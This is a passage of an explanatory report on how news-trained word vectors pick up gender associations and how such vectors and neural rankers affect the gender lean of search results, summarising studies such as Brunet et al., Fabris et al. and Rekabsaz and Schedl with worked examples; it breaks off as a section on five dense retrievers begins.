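Here #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and |D| is the total number of pairs. PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. So word2vec in effect compresses a table of PMI values, although the program never computes the table.

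Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs. "Nurse" is in 1,000 of them, "she" in 20,000 and "he" in 60,000.

| | Pairs in total | Pairs with "nurse" | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 20,000 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | ln 2.5 = 0.92 |
| he | 60,000 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | ln 0.67 = −0.41 |

"She" is in 2% of all pairs, so by chance it would be in 20 of the 1,000 pairs with "nurse". It is in 50. "He" is in 40, but by chance it would be in 60. With one fake pair for every real one, the training data contains 50 real pairs of "nurse" and "she" and about 20 fake ones, and the product of the two vectors settles at the logarithm of 50/20. For "he", the product settles at the logarithm of 40/60, which is 1.32 lower. With five fake pairs for every real one (k = 5), both products fall by 1.61, so the gap stays the same.

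That gap depends on only two percentages. Of the pairs with "she", 0.25% contain "nurse", compared with 0.067% of the pairs with "he". If the newspaper wrote about women three times as often but in the same roles, "she" would be in 60,000 pairs, 150 of them with "nurse". The percentage would still be 0.25% and the gap would be the same, because PMI corrects for how rarely women appear but not for the roles they appear in.

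This makes the 26% in the monitoring project less important for word vectors than it looks, and the differences between roles more important. A rough calculation with the print and broadcast figures from Macharia and colleagues shows how the correction works:

| People in the news | Women's share | Relative to women's overall share (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homemakers and parents | 73% | 2.8 |
| Doctors and health specialists | 32% | 1.2 |
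| Lawyers and judges | 25% | 0.96 |
| Politicians | 19% | 0.73 |
| Police and military | 9% | 0.35 |

By this measure, doctors lean slightly towards women, although about two thirds of the doctors in the news are men. The figures are counts of people in 2025, not of words in older articles, so they aren't a basis for predicting what any particular model learns. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman" in the Google News vectors.

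Real vectors only approximate the PMI table. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with 500 numbers per word, it fell between 6% and 36% short of the best possible value of its training objective, depending on k. With 1,000 numbers, it fell 6% to 7% short. The Google News vectors have 300 numbers per word. The errors fall mostly on rare pairs, because training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more.

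The formula also doesn't directly cover comparisons between two word vectors. It relates a word's vector to a context vector, and most users discard the context vectors after training. A program that compares "nurse" with "she" is comparing two word vectors, which should be similar if the two words appear near similar words, whether or not they often occur together. Levy and Goldberg find this intuitive but say they know of no formal proof.

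### What writers leave unsaid

Counting how often two words occur together can be misleading, even in a very large corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". A program that relied on such phrases would rate "nurse" as more male than "quarterback". This happens because of reporting bias: writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected and leave it out when they think readers will assume it.

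The phrase "male nurse" pulls "nurse" towards "he", but in the Google News vectors "nurse" is still closer to the female words. This is probably because the vectors depend on all the contexts a word shares with other words, and "male" is only one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that "nurse" is equally associated with "pregnant", "husband" and "male", while "she" is associated only with "pregnant" and "husband", and "he" only with "male". The vectors are then (1, 1, 1) for "nurse", (1, 1, 0) for "she" and (0, 0, 1) for "he". The cosine is 0.82 for "nurse" and "she" and 0.58 for "nurse" and "he", so "nurse" is closer to "she" even though it shares "male" with "he".

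Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly suggest that vectors can avoid reporting bias in some cases because the training is "second-order", meaning that it goes beyond counting how often two words occur together. They add that this training needs large amounts of text. Reporting bias may still affect the vectors to some extent. The word "male" falls on the female side of their gender direction, though not as far as "female" does, and they speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" and "male escort" are responsible.

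### Tracing a stereotype to single articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked which documents a stereotype comes from. Their main corpus was about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and their main measure was the WEAT score for science and arts words. In principle the method is simple. Remove an article, train the vectors again, and see how far the score changes:

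contribution of an article = score with it − score without it

Doing this 1.4 million times is impossible in practice. It also wouldn't work for a single article, because training starts from random numbers and the score varies from run to run. With GloVe, the score averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and one article typically changes it by far less than 0.12.

The team therefore estimated each article's contribution without retraining. They subtracted the article's pairs from the count table and calculated how far the affected word vectors would move in response. To make this manageable, they held the context vectors and the b and c terms fixed, so that each word's vector could be worked out separately:

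new w_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ (g_i′ − g_i)

Here g_i is the slope of the loss for word i with the original counts, g_i′ is the slope after removing the article, and H_i measures how sharply the loss curves around the current vector. A frequent word has many pairs that hold its vector in place, so the curvature is high and the vector hardly moves, while a rare word's vector moves more easily.

They checked the estimates by removing whole groups of articles and training new vectors five times for each group. The predicted and actual scores agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985 for each combination of corpus and test), although the method underestimated changes large enough to reverse the score.

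Most articles made almost no difference. In six trials, the team removed 10,000 *New York Times* articles at random, and the score never changed significantly. When they removed the 1,000 articles (0.07% of the corpus) that their method ranked as contributing most, the score reversed, so that science words leaned more female than arts words. Removing the top 10,000 also reduced the score of word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the team had chosen the articles by their effect on GloVe. The vectors remained about as good at ordinary analogies as before.

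The articles that raised the score were mostly about male scientists and engineers. An obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory", was at the top of the list, and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list made up almost entirely of men, was further down. The articles that lowered the score included interviews with female doctors and scientists, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", and several reports on hormone therapy, which presumably put words for women near words for research. A few articles had puzzling effects, such as an events guide for Long Island that raised the score although it mentioned an astronomy evening run by a group for women in science.

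Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only words with similar meanings. This is good evidence that indirect context affects the vectors. An article can apparently shift the vector for "science" without using the word, by changing which words appear near related words.

The result probably reflects how WEAT works more than it shows that a thousand articles carry the newspaper's stereotype about science. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. Rare words moved furthest when articles were removed, as expected from the formula. Each list has only eight words, so moving one or two of them a long way can change the average. Brunet and colleagues describe this as a weakness that someone could exploit to manipulate the score. They did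 find that the science and arts words also shifted in the expected direction along a gender axis, but that check used the same word lists. It is unclear whether removing the articles would make "engineer" or "nurse" any more neutral.

### Is news special?

A model can learn to associate science with men from articles that are accurate in every detail, so the stereotype is not necessarily the newspaper's fault. The *New York Times* accurately reported the gender of the astronomers who died and of the scientists whom the Academy elected.

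Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the news-based and web-based rankings of occupations, which suggests that the pattern is not confined to news. The comparison is imperfect because the training methods also differed and a crawl of the web picks up a lot of news. Lauscher and Glavaš used the same method on web text and Wikipedia and found the career and family score only slightly higher for web text (1.9) than for Wikipedia (1.8), but they did not include a news corpus.

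Brunet and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison by training GloVe vectors on the Simple English edition of Wikipedia as well as on the *New York Times*. The science and arts score was 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the *New York Times*. This difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and the newspaper vectors also had more dimensions and came from a corpus more than fifty times the size. None of this suggests that news is much more stereotyped than an encyclopedia or the web in general.

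Journalists still choose whom to interview. Women are 25% of the lawyers and judges in the news, whereas Macharia and colleagues cite research in 11 countries that found 47% of lawyers were women. But women's share of everyone in the news is almost the same 25%, so the shortage of female lawyers and judges seems to be part of women's general underrepresentation in the news, and PMI would largely cancel it.

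Macharia and colleagues also say that 65% to 75% of gender inequality in the news "cannot be explained" by reality. The figure comes from comparing countries' scores for equality in the news with their scores on other gender indices. It is the share of the variation between countries that the other indices leave unexplained, so it does not measure how much more unequal the news is than life.

Some evidence suggests that news-trained vectors change with events. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* trained vectors on Kenya's *Daily Nation* from 1998 to 2019. The gender leaning of leadership words tracked the shares of parliamentary seats that men and women held, with a correlation of 0.89 for GloVe and 0.84 for word2vec. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two series that both drift over twenty years can easily correlate. Over the whole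 period, however, women remained associated with domestic words and men with words for influence.

On the whole, the evidence doesn't support blaming journalism in particular for the stereotypes in word vectors. Most other text that people have tested contains them too, and the vectors partly record who actually holds which job. The arithmetic of PMI also suggests that a newsroom could cover equal numbers of women and men without changing the associations, if the additional women appeared in the same roles as before. Quoting more women as engineers or generals would change the associations.

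News articles have been used to train language models, but there seems to be no published figure for their share of the text behind today's leading models. Urchs and colleagues describe RealNews, a collection of 120 GB of articles from 2016 to 2019 that researchers extracted from a public archive of web pages for training and testing language models. Current models also learn by predicting words from long passages, so the PMI result does not apply directly to them. If they pick up similar associations from other text, as word vectors do, leaving out the news would not be enough to remove the stereotypes.

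## How do news-trained word vectors change the order of search results?

The best-known account of how word vectors could affect a ranking is a thought experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Someone searches for "cmu computer science phd student" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University), and the university's directory contains 127 student pages that differ only in the students' names. Word vectors can help with this search because they show that "phd student" and "graduate research assistant" are related terms. But they also place computer science terms closer to men's names than to women's, so they would push the page of a student named John above that of a student named Mary.

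The paper calls this a "hypothetical example" and reports no experiment in which a search engine ranked the 127 pages. To show that the vectors treat the names differently, it offers another analogy, "John is to computer programmer as Mary is to homemaker", which is open to the same objection as the famous analogy about man and woman. The WEAT results for names are better evidence, but they compare career words such as "salary" and "office" with family words, and the words tested do not include computer science.

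### The ranking method behind the example

Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a short 2016 paper by Eric Nalisnick and others as evidence that word vectors can improve web search. *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking* (Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2016) describes the same method at greater length.

The method addresses a weakness of counting words. One example in the paper compares two passages that each mention Albuquerque once. The first describes the city, and the second describes how Bill Gates and Paul Allen demonstrated software there. A lexical ranker cannot identify which passage is about Albuquerque, but words such as "population" and "metropolitan" indicate that it is the first.

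Word2vec learns a word vector and a context vector for each word. Most users discard the context vectors, but Mitra and colleagues keep both. Comparing two word vectors finds words of the same type, so the nearest neighbours of "yale" include "harvard" and "nyu". Comparing the word vector for "yale" with context vectors finds words that occur alongside it, such as "faculty" and "alumni". The second comparison is more useful in search, because a page about Yale is more likely to discuss its faculty than to list other universities.

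The score of a page D for a query Q is

DESM(Q, D) = (1/|Q|) Σ cos(q, D̄)

Here q is the word vector of a query word, and D̄ is the average of the context vectors of all the words on the page, each scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all |Q| query words.

Mitra and colleagues trained one version of this model on 618,644,170 queries from one week of August 2014, sampled from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the other on about 342 million sentences from web pages in Bing's index. Neither version was trained on news. The vectors reflect the text used to train them. In the version trained on queries, the context words closest to "seahawks", an American football team, include "jerseys", "tshirts" and "hats", which people shop for. In vectors trained on news, the closest words would probably come from match reports.

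The thought experiment therefore combines one project's vectors with another's ranking method. Vectors trained on search queries may well have gender associations too, but measurements of the Google News vectors can't show whether they do.

The method also works only in combination with another search method. Mitra and colleagues measured search quality with NDCG, a score that is higher when the best pages are near the top (here out of 100). When the model reordered pages that Bing had already fetched, it scored 47.9 for the first ten results, against 44.8 for BM25. But it scored only 0.8, against 37.5 for BM25, when it had to choose from every page in the test set, because it gave high scores to too many loosely related pages. For the query "cambridge", for example, a passage about Oxford scored almost as high as one about Cambridge. A weighted mixture of the model and BM25 scored 37.9,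 slightly better than BM25 alone.

This weakness would not protect Mary, because her page and John's contain the same query words. A lexical first stage would retrieve both pages or neither. If BM25 and vector scores were combined, BM25 would add the same amount to each page's score, and any difference between the vector scores would remain, though smaller.

### How much a name can matter

Suppose, with invented figures, that each page has ten terms. The nine that the pages share have an average similarity of 0.40 to the query, while "John" has a similarity of 0.12 and "Mary" 0.06. A ranker that simply averages these similarities gives

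John: (9 × 0.40 + 0.12) / 10 = 0.372

Mary: (9 × 0.40 + 0.06) / 10 = 0.366

John's page comes first. BM25 gives the two pages the same score, so something unrelated to relevance has to break the tie, such as which page the search engine stored first.

Both names lower their pages' scores because neither is closely related to computer science. Mitra and colleagues' model skips words that are missing from its vocabulary, so it would score the page of a student with a very rare name on the nine shared terms alone. That page would score 0.400 and rank above both John's and Mary's.

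In such a directory, the ranker in effect ranks students by their names' vectors, which reflect more than gender. Famous people called John in the corpus, for example, might also raise or lower the score of a student with that name. Comparing one man with one woman cannot separate these effects. A proper swap test would swap many men's and women's names into the same page and compare the average scores.

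The gap also shrinks as pages get longer, because the name is a smaller share of the text:

| Terms on each page | John | Mary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37200 | 0.36600 | 0.00600 |
| 100 | 0.39720 | 0.39660 | 0.00060 |
| 1,000 | 0.39972 | 0.39966 | 0.00006 |

Repeating the name widens the gap again. If it appears five times among 100 terms, the gap is about 0.003.

Other differences between pages easily outweigh a name. Replacing a word on Mary's page that has a similarity of 0.10 with a more relevant one at 0.40 would raise her score five times as much as her name lowers it. This ratio holds for pages of any length, but long pages differ in many words, so their scores are seldom close enough for a name to decide the order. The effect matters most for short, formulaic texts such as directory entries, where dozens of pages can be nearly tied.

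In a small experiment, Mitra and colleagues replaced "Cambridge" with "Giraffe" in a short passage about Cambridge, and its score for the query "cambridge" fell from −0.062 to −0.076. An ordinary passage about giraffes scored −0.102. Removing the query word therefore lowered the score by only about a third of the gap between the original passage and an irrelevant one. Swapping one first name for another should usually change the score much less.

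The simple average also leaves out a step in cosine similarity, which is to divide by the length of the page's average vector. That length depends on how similar the words on the page are to one another. Suppose the nine shared terms have a similarity of 0.40 to each other, and each name is as similar to those terms as it is to the query (0.12 for "John" and 0.06 for "Mary"). "John" then makes the average vector slightly longer than "Mary" does, and the division removes most of the lead of John's page, which scores 0.581 to 0.580 for Mary's. If "John" had a similarity of 0.14 to the page's other words instead of 0.12, Mary's page would come first.

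If the vectors place John closer to computer science, his page always ranks above an otherwise identical one when the ranking uses a plain average, but with cosine similarity the order depends on the rest of the page.

### A test on half a million news articles

Fabris and colleagues put the Google News vectors into working rankers and used them to search Robust04, a standard test collection of news articles. They measured how far the results lean towards the same gender as the query, rather than swapping names on otherwise identical pages.

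Their measure is called Gender Stereotype Reinforcement (GSR). It starts from each word's lean along the gender direction, which is 0.31 for "sister" and −0.22 for "brother". The calculation then has four steps:

1. A query's lean is the average lean of its words, leaving out very common words such as "the".
2. An article's lean is the same kind of average, but it also leaves out any word that is in the query. Otherwise every article containing the query words would seem to agree with the query.
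3. The lean of a list of results is a weighted average over its articles. The article at rank k has a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1), so the first counts 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.50, because readers pay most attention to the top.
4. GSR is the slope of the straight line that best fits the results' lean against the queries' lean.

In symbols, with x for the lean of a query, y for the lean of its results, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over all queries,

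GSR = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

For example, suppose three queries lean −0.10, 0 and 0.10, and their results lean −0.01, 0 and 0.02. The slope is (0.001 + 0.002) / 0.02 = 0.15. When a query leans 0.10 further towards women, its results lean about 0.015 further towards women.

Fabris and colleagues chose the slope over a correlation because a correlation shows only how predictably the results lean, not how far. A ranker whose results always moved slightly in the stereotyped direction would have a high correlation but a slope close to zero.

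The first tests of the GSR measure used artificial collections. In one, every document was a sentence such as "The woman is an electrician" or "The man is a nurse". An imaginary search engine that returned only the stereotyped sentence for each job scored 1.61. One that returned both sentences scored 0, and one that returned only the counter-stereotyped sentence scored −1.61. In another collection, the sentences paired jobs with traits, as in "The plumber is hardworking", and mentioned no women or men. The fully stereotyped engine then scored only 0.16. The measure can evidently detect an indirect stereotype, but the score was about ten times as high when the sentences contained words such as "man" and "woman".

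The order of results also affects a list's measured gender lean, but only slightly. For the query "electrician", a list with the man's sentence first and the woman's second scores −0.0038, which is slightly male. The word "woman" is further from neutral than "man", but the woman's sentence has less weight because it ranks lower.

The real queries in Robust04 are less tidy than these, and few are about jobs. The most female include "women in parliaments", "osteoporosis" and one about income from quilts. The most male include "cigar smoking", one about tax evasion and one about a ban on leg traps. No query leans further than −0.10 towards men, but several lean well past 0.10 towards women. Queries far from the average have the most influence on a slope, so GSR here depends heavily on a few searches about women or women's health.

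### Why a perfect ranker scores above zero

A ranker that returned exactly the relevant articles would have a GSR of 0.085, because articles on a topic share a vocabulary. Someone searching for "osteoporosis" needs articles that discuss oestrogen and the menopause, and those words are associated with women even when the article is fair.

Some of the 0.085 may also come from stereotypes in the coverage itself, which the measure cannot separate from the ordinary language of a topic.

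The baseline is therefore 0.085, not zero. A search engine could reach zero for "women in parliaments" only by returning articles with less about women than the searcher wants. For each query, Fabris and colleagues compare as many results as there are relevant articles, so that the lists from the perfect ranker and the real ranker are the same length.

### What the rankers added

The table gives GSR for eight rankers and the percentage by which each exceeds the perfect ranker. The last column shows the measurement repeated with a second set of vectors, trained on web pages with fastText, a method related to word2vec. Tf-idf and query likelihood are lexical rankers like BM25. DRMM and MatchPyramid are the two neural rankers.

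| Ranker | GSR | Excess, measured with Google News vectors | Excess, measured with web vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranker | 0.085 | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged Google News vectors | 0.16 | 84% | 62% |
| The same, with more weight on rare words | 0.15 | 77% | 64% |
| Averaged web vectors | 0.12 | 46% | 58% |
| DRMM | 0.11 | 28% | 24% |
| BM25 | 0.094 | 11% | 14% |
| Tf-idf | 0.095 | 11% | 14% |
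| MatchPyramid | 0.090 | 6% | 4% |
| Query likelihood | 0.089 | 4% | 12% |

The 84% excess is a percentage of a small number. If one query is neutral and another leans 0.10 towards women, the second query's results lean about 0.016 further towards women with averaged Google News vectors, and 0.0085 further with the perfect ranker. The difference is about 0.0075 per word, equivalent to replacing two or three neutral words in every hundred with "sister". A reader may or may not notice that over a page of results.

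BM25 is a useful check on the method because its 11% excess cannot come from a learned stereotype and probably comes from chance and ordinary search errors. MatchPyramid's excess is smaller, at 6%, so the audit provides no evidence that this ranker reinforced stereotypes. DRMM's 28% is harder to explain this way, though it is far below the figure for averaged vectors. The differences among the lowest-scoring rankers mean little, since query likelihood's excess rises from 4% to 12% when measured with the second set of vectors.

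It is easy to see why averaged vectors do worst. The cosine similarity between a query and an article is a sum of contributions from all directions, and the contribution of the gender direction is

lean of query × lean of article

if both average vectors have length 1. Suppose that a query leans 0.20 and that two articles lean 0.10 and −0.05. The female-leaning article gains 0.020 and the other loses 0.010, so gender puts 0.030 between them. For a query that leans only 0.02, the gap is 0.003. The ranker adds this product to every score, whether or not gender has anything to do with what the searcher wants.

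BM25 has no such term. In DRMM and MatchPyramid, training may have reduced the effect of gender, but both networks are also designed differently from the averaging rankers. DRMM, for instance, compares every query word with every word in the article, so its score doesn't depend on a single average.

The web vectors produced much the same problem as the news vectors. The ranker built on news vectors has a larger excess than the one built on web vectors when measured with Google News vectors (84% against 46%), but the two are close when measured with web vectors (62% and 58%). This agrees with the earlier comparisons of corpora, in which news was not much more stereotyped than other text.

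### Is the measure circular?

GSR uses word vectors to score rankers that are also built from word vectors. The overlap is almost complete for the ranker that averages Google News vectors. That ranker places articles higher when their gender lean matches the query's, and GSR then measures the match with the same gender direction, so a high score is close to inevitable.

Each ranker's excess is larger when it is measured with the same vectors the ranker uses. Switching the measurement from Google News vectors to web vectors lowered the Google News ranker's excess from 84% to 62% and raised the web ranker's from 46% to 58%. Perhaps a quarter of the 84% comes from using the same vectors for ranking and measurement, and the rest does not depend on that overlap.

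Fabris and colleagues report that the two sets of vectors put the systems in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Many of the systems are closely related, because the comparison includes repeat runs with debiased vectors. The high correlation is good evidence that the order does not depend on one particular corpus, but it doesn't show that either set measures stereotypes correctly, because both could have the same flaw. For example, both sets were trained on English text and give each word only one vector, so both could mix the two meanings of "labor".

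Fabris and colleagues used a simpler check that avoids most of the circularity. They counted first names and words such as "aunt" in each article, and classed the article as female if it mentioned women more often than men and as male if it mentioned men more often. They then compared each ranker's results with the relevant articles. With averaged Google News vectors, the more female a query was, the more often the ranker returned too many female articles, and male-leaning queries showed the opposite. The trend was weaker for averaged web vectors, and query likelihood and MatchPyramid showed no consistent trend.

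In the audit's most convincing result, the rankers with high GSR are the ones that return too many articles about the expected gender. The audit still uses the vectors to determine each query's gender lean, but it classifies the articles by counting words.

### Stereotypes or bad search?

The rankers with the highest GSR were also poor at finding relevant articles. On average, fewer than two of the first ten results were relevant with averaged Google News vectors, compared with almost three for MatchPyramid and between four and five for DRMM. A public search engine is therefore unlikely to rely on averaged vectors alone.

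Poor search cannot by itself explain a high GSR, since a ranker that returned random articles would be even worse at search but would score about zero. The errors have to lean towards the same gender as the query, but they can do so without involving a stereotype. For example, a ranker might respond to "women clergy" with articles about women in other occupations, which is the same kind of mistake as returning Oxford for "cambridge". The results would lean too far towards women because the ranker failed to match "clergy".

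The audit does not separate the two kinds of error. That would require reading the irrelevant articles that raised the score for queries such as "osteoporosis" or "child labor" to check whether they pair the topic with a belief about women or are just off topic.

A more accurate neural ranker does not always have a lower GSR. DRMM found relevant articles far more reliably than MatchPyramid, but its excess GSR was more than four times as large.

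A lexical ranker selects only candidates that contain at least some of the query words, which should prevent the worst errors. The 84% probably reflects averaged vectors used without such a filter, and the effect could be much smaller in a complete search engine.

### What GSR can miss

GSR averages words without regard to grammar, so it misses negation, as Fabris and colleagues acknowledge. An article that mocks the idea that nurses must be women contains much the same words as one that takes the idea for granted, so it would get a similar score.

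The audit also relies on a single gender direction. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that in GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, the main direction accounts for only about 48% of the variation among the differences between female and male words, while the first five together account for nearly 80%. The WEAT score stayed fairly stable whichever single direction they removed, so the associations it measures seem to be spread over many directions. A ranker could respond to some of these associations without changing its GSR much, so the vectors could affect search results more than the audit suggests.

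In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers have done little to validate other measures of gender bias in search, and that different measures can give conflicting results for the same system. They describe a 2022 study by Klasnja and others in which several measures agreed about the most and least biased queries but often disagreed about those in between. Small changes to the lists of gendered words also changed the scores.

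Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two lists of results for the same query and say which is more biased, which is easier than rating a single list. Without such a test, we do not know whether people would judge the results from averaged vectors to be more stereotyped than those from BM25. The queries already exist, and the two rankers differ enough on GSR that people should notice a difference if GSR is a good measure.

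## Do neural search systems favour text about men?

Fabris and colleagues measured whether search results lean towards the same gender as the query. A ranker could do well on that measure and still return more text about men than about women for almost every query. Research on this male skew in neural rankers goes back to *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020), which compared BM25 with six neural rankers on about 8.8 million short web passages, using 1,765 real Bing queries that don't mention gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

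All six neural rankers reordered passages that BM25 had fetched. Four were older networks (KNRM, ConvKNRM, PACRR and MatchPyramid) that started from GloVe vectors, two were versions of the language model BERT, and none used the Google News vectors.

### Counting gendered words in the results

For each query, Rekabsaz and Schedl gave every passage near the top of the list a male score and a female score, and calculated

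Rank Bias = average male score − average female score

They then averaged this over all the queries. A positive average means the results mention men more than women. The scores come from two lists of 32 words each, one with words such as "he" and "man" and the other with words such as "she" and "woman". The term-frequency version counts how often each listed word occurs in the passage and adds up the logarithms of these counts. The yes-or-no version gives 1 if the passage contains any word on the list and 0 otherwise.

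Here is an invented list of three passages:

| Passage | Gendered words | Male score (frequency) | Female score (frequency) | Male score (yes/no) | Female score (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "he" four times | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | "she" twice | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "man" twice, "her" once | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rank Bias is 0.69 − 0.23 = 0.46 in the frequency version and 0 in the yes-or-no version. Under the printed formula, a word that occurs once adds nothing to the frequency score because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the single "her" in the third passage counts only in the yes-or-no version.

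For the top ten results, the real scores were these:

| Ranker | Rank Bias (frequency) | Rank Bias (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| KNRM | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.081 | 0.047 |
| PACRR | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| BERT-Base | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| BERT-Large | 0.090 | 0.052 |

Every ranker returned more text about men than about women, and the imbalance was larger for every neural ranker than for BM25. Rekabsaz and Schedl repeated the comparison with other list lengths and with a variant of the measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The neural rankers showed a larger imbalance than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons.

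By the yes-or-no scores, a page of ten BM25 results has on average 0.39 more passages that mention a man than passages that mention a woman. With BERT-Base the figure is 0.56, a difference of 0.17 passages per page, or about one extra passage in every six pages. A single user would be unlikely to notice this, but it could add up over millions of searches.

### What the scores leave out

The level of these scores means little, because the queries are not typical. For each of the seven rankers, Rekabsaz and Schedl picked the 500 queries whose results leaned furthest towards men and the 500 whose results leaned furthest towards women, which gave 3,924 different queries. Crowd workers then sorted these, and the researchers kept only the ones that name no gender. An ordinary sample of searches would probably produce less gendered results, and the average might differ.

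Rank Bias also doesn't correct for how often the collection itself mentions men and women. If the 8.8 million passages mention men more often, a ranker that picked passages at random would also have a positive score. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge this. The useful part of their study is the comparison between the seven rankers, which they point out is unaffected because all seven searched the same passages.

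Even those comparisons measure male skew, not stereotypes. A ranker that returned only passages about women for "nurse" and only passages about men for "engineer" could still have a Rank Bias of zero, because the two scores could cancel out when averaged.

Later measurements only partly agree with the 2020 ones. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, measured Rank Bias again on the 1,765 queries. PACRR and ConvKNRM both scored 0.080 on the top ten, well above BM25 at 0.062. But a ranker built on a small language model called Backpack scored 0.064, almost the same as BM25, although it was far better at finding relevant passages. (Their printed formula subtracts the male score from the female one, which would make all these results lean female. This is probably a slip, since they describe their method as the one from 2020.)

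In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) had people label the passages instead of relying on word counts. For 20 of the 1,765 queries, they compared the shares of readers' attention that went to male-leaning and female-leaning passages, giving more weight to higher positions. The gap was 3.5 percentage points for BM25 and 0.9 for BERT-Large. BERT-Large also had the smaller gap on two other sets of queries. Twenty queries are too few to settle the matter, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect from the 2020 study.

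Some older neural rankers increase the skew towards text about men, but there is no good reason to assume that every ranker that uses a language model does.

### Pre-training text or relevance labels?

A neural ranker can pick up gender bias at two stages. It may inherit bias from the text used to train its word vectors or language model, before it is trained on any queries. It may also learn bias later from relevance labels, which record the passages that people judged to answer each query. Biased labels would affect even a network that started with random weights.

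Rekabsaz and Schedl tested the first possibility by training each of the four older networks twice, once starting from GloVe vectors and once from random numbers. Starting from GloVe increased the male skew or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. This is limited evidence, because the 64 comparisons come from only four pairs of networks, each measured in 16 ways, and no change was larger than 0.02.

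PACRR and ConvKNRM had a higher Rank Bias than BM25 in the top ten results even when they started from random word vectors instead of GloVe's. GloVe therefore cannot have caused that difference, which must come from the labels or the design of the networks.

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, looked for bias in the relevance labels themselves. They took 51,827 queries from the same Bing collection, excluding those from the 2020 study, and trained a classifier to sort them into female, male and neutral. The classifier was about 86% accurate. They then used a program that counts words in psychological categories to compare the passages labelled relevant for 1,405 queries of each kind.

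Passages for female queries contained more words for anxiety and sadness, while passages for male queries contained more words for anger, power and achievement. Bigdeli and colleagues regard many of these differences as stereotypes. However, the passages for female queries also contained more words for reasoning, which is not a common stereotype of women.

However, the female and male queries ask about different things. A query about early signs of pregnancy needs a different passage from one about a Roman king, and the passages would differ in tone even if the labellers had no bias. Showing bias in the labels would require cases where a labeller preferred a stereotyped passage to an equally good one. The study also found that relevant passages for neutral queries, which name no gender, leaned towards neither gender. The male skew of 2020 arose on queries of this kind, so the study gives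 no sign that the labels caused it.

A later experiment provides some support for the labels as a cause. In *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues reduced gender bias in neural rankers by balancing the labels with matched pairs of queries, without changing the training method. But balanced labels might also counteract bias from the pre-training text, so the result does not show where the bias came from.

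### Changing only the gendered words

A swap test avoids the problem of differing topics because the two texts differ only in gender. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard dataset for testing search this way. It has 118 queries that name no gender, on subjects such as careers, child care and appearance. Each query comes with one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, for a total of 708 documents.

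For the query "how to become ceo", one version of the relevant document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?" The other two versions have "women" or "people" in place of "men". Two reviewers also judged whether people would expect each query to lean towards women or men, so researchers can check whether a system's rankings follow the stereotype. The dataset is small, and Krieg and colleagues note that its creator and both reviewers were women with a Western background.

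A good ranker might reasonably rank a gender-neutral page about how people become CEOs above pages about how women or men do, because the gendered pages answer a narrower question than the searcher asked. It has no such reason to rank the men's page above the women's.

In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (2022), Krieg and colleagues used the same documents to test human judges. They had 50 crowd workers rate each document for six of the queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). For five of the six relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher average rating. The largest gap was for "how to easily clean at home", where the female version averaged 2.10 and the male version 1.76.

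None of those five differences was statistically significant. The experiment's only significant difference went against the stereotype. For "what is considered plus size", the male version of the irrelevant document scored 1.00 and the female version 0.70. With twelve comparisons, there is a 46% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. So the experiment doesn't show that gendered words change people's relevance labels, though it is too small to exclude a modest effect.

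### Inside five rankers

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, used Grep-BiasIR to find which parts of a ranker respond to gender. They studied five small bi-encoders, which score a document by multiplying its vector by the query's.

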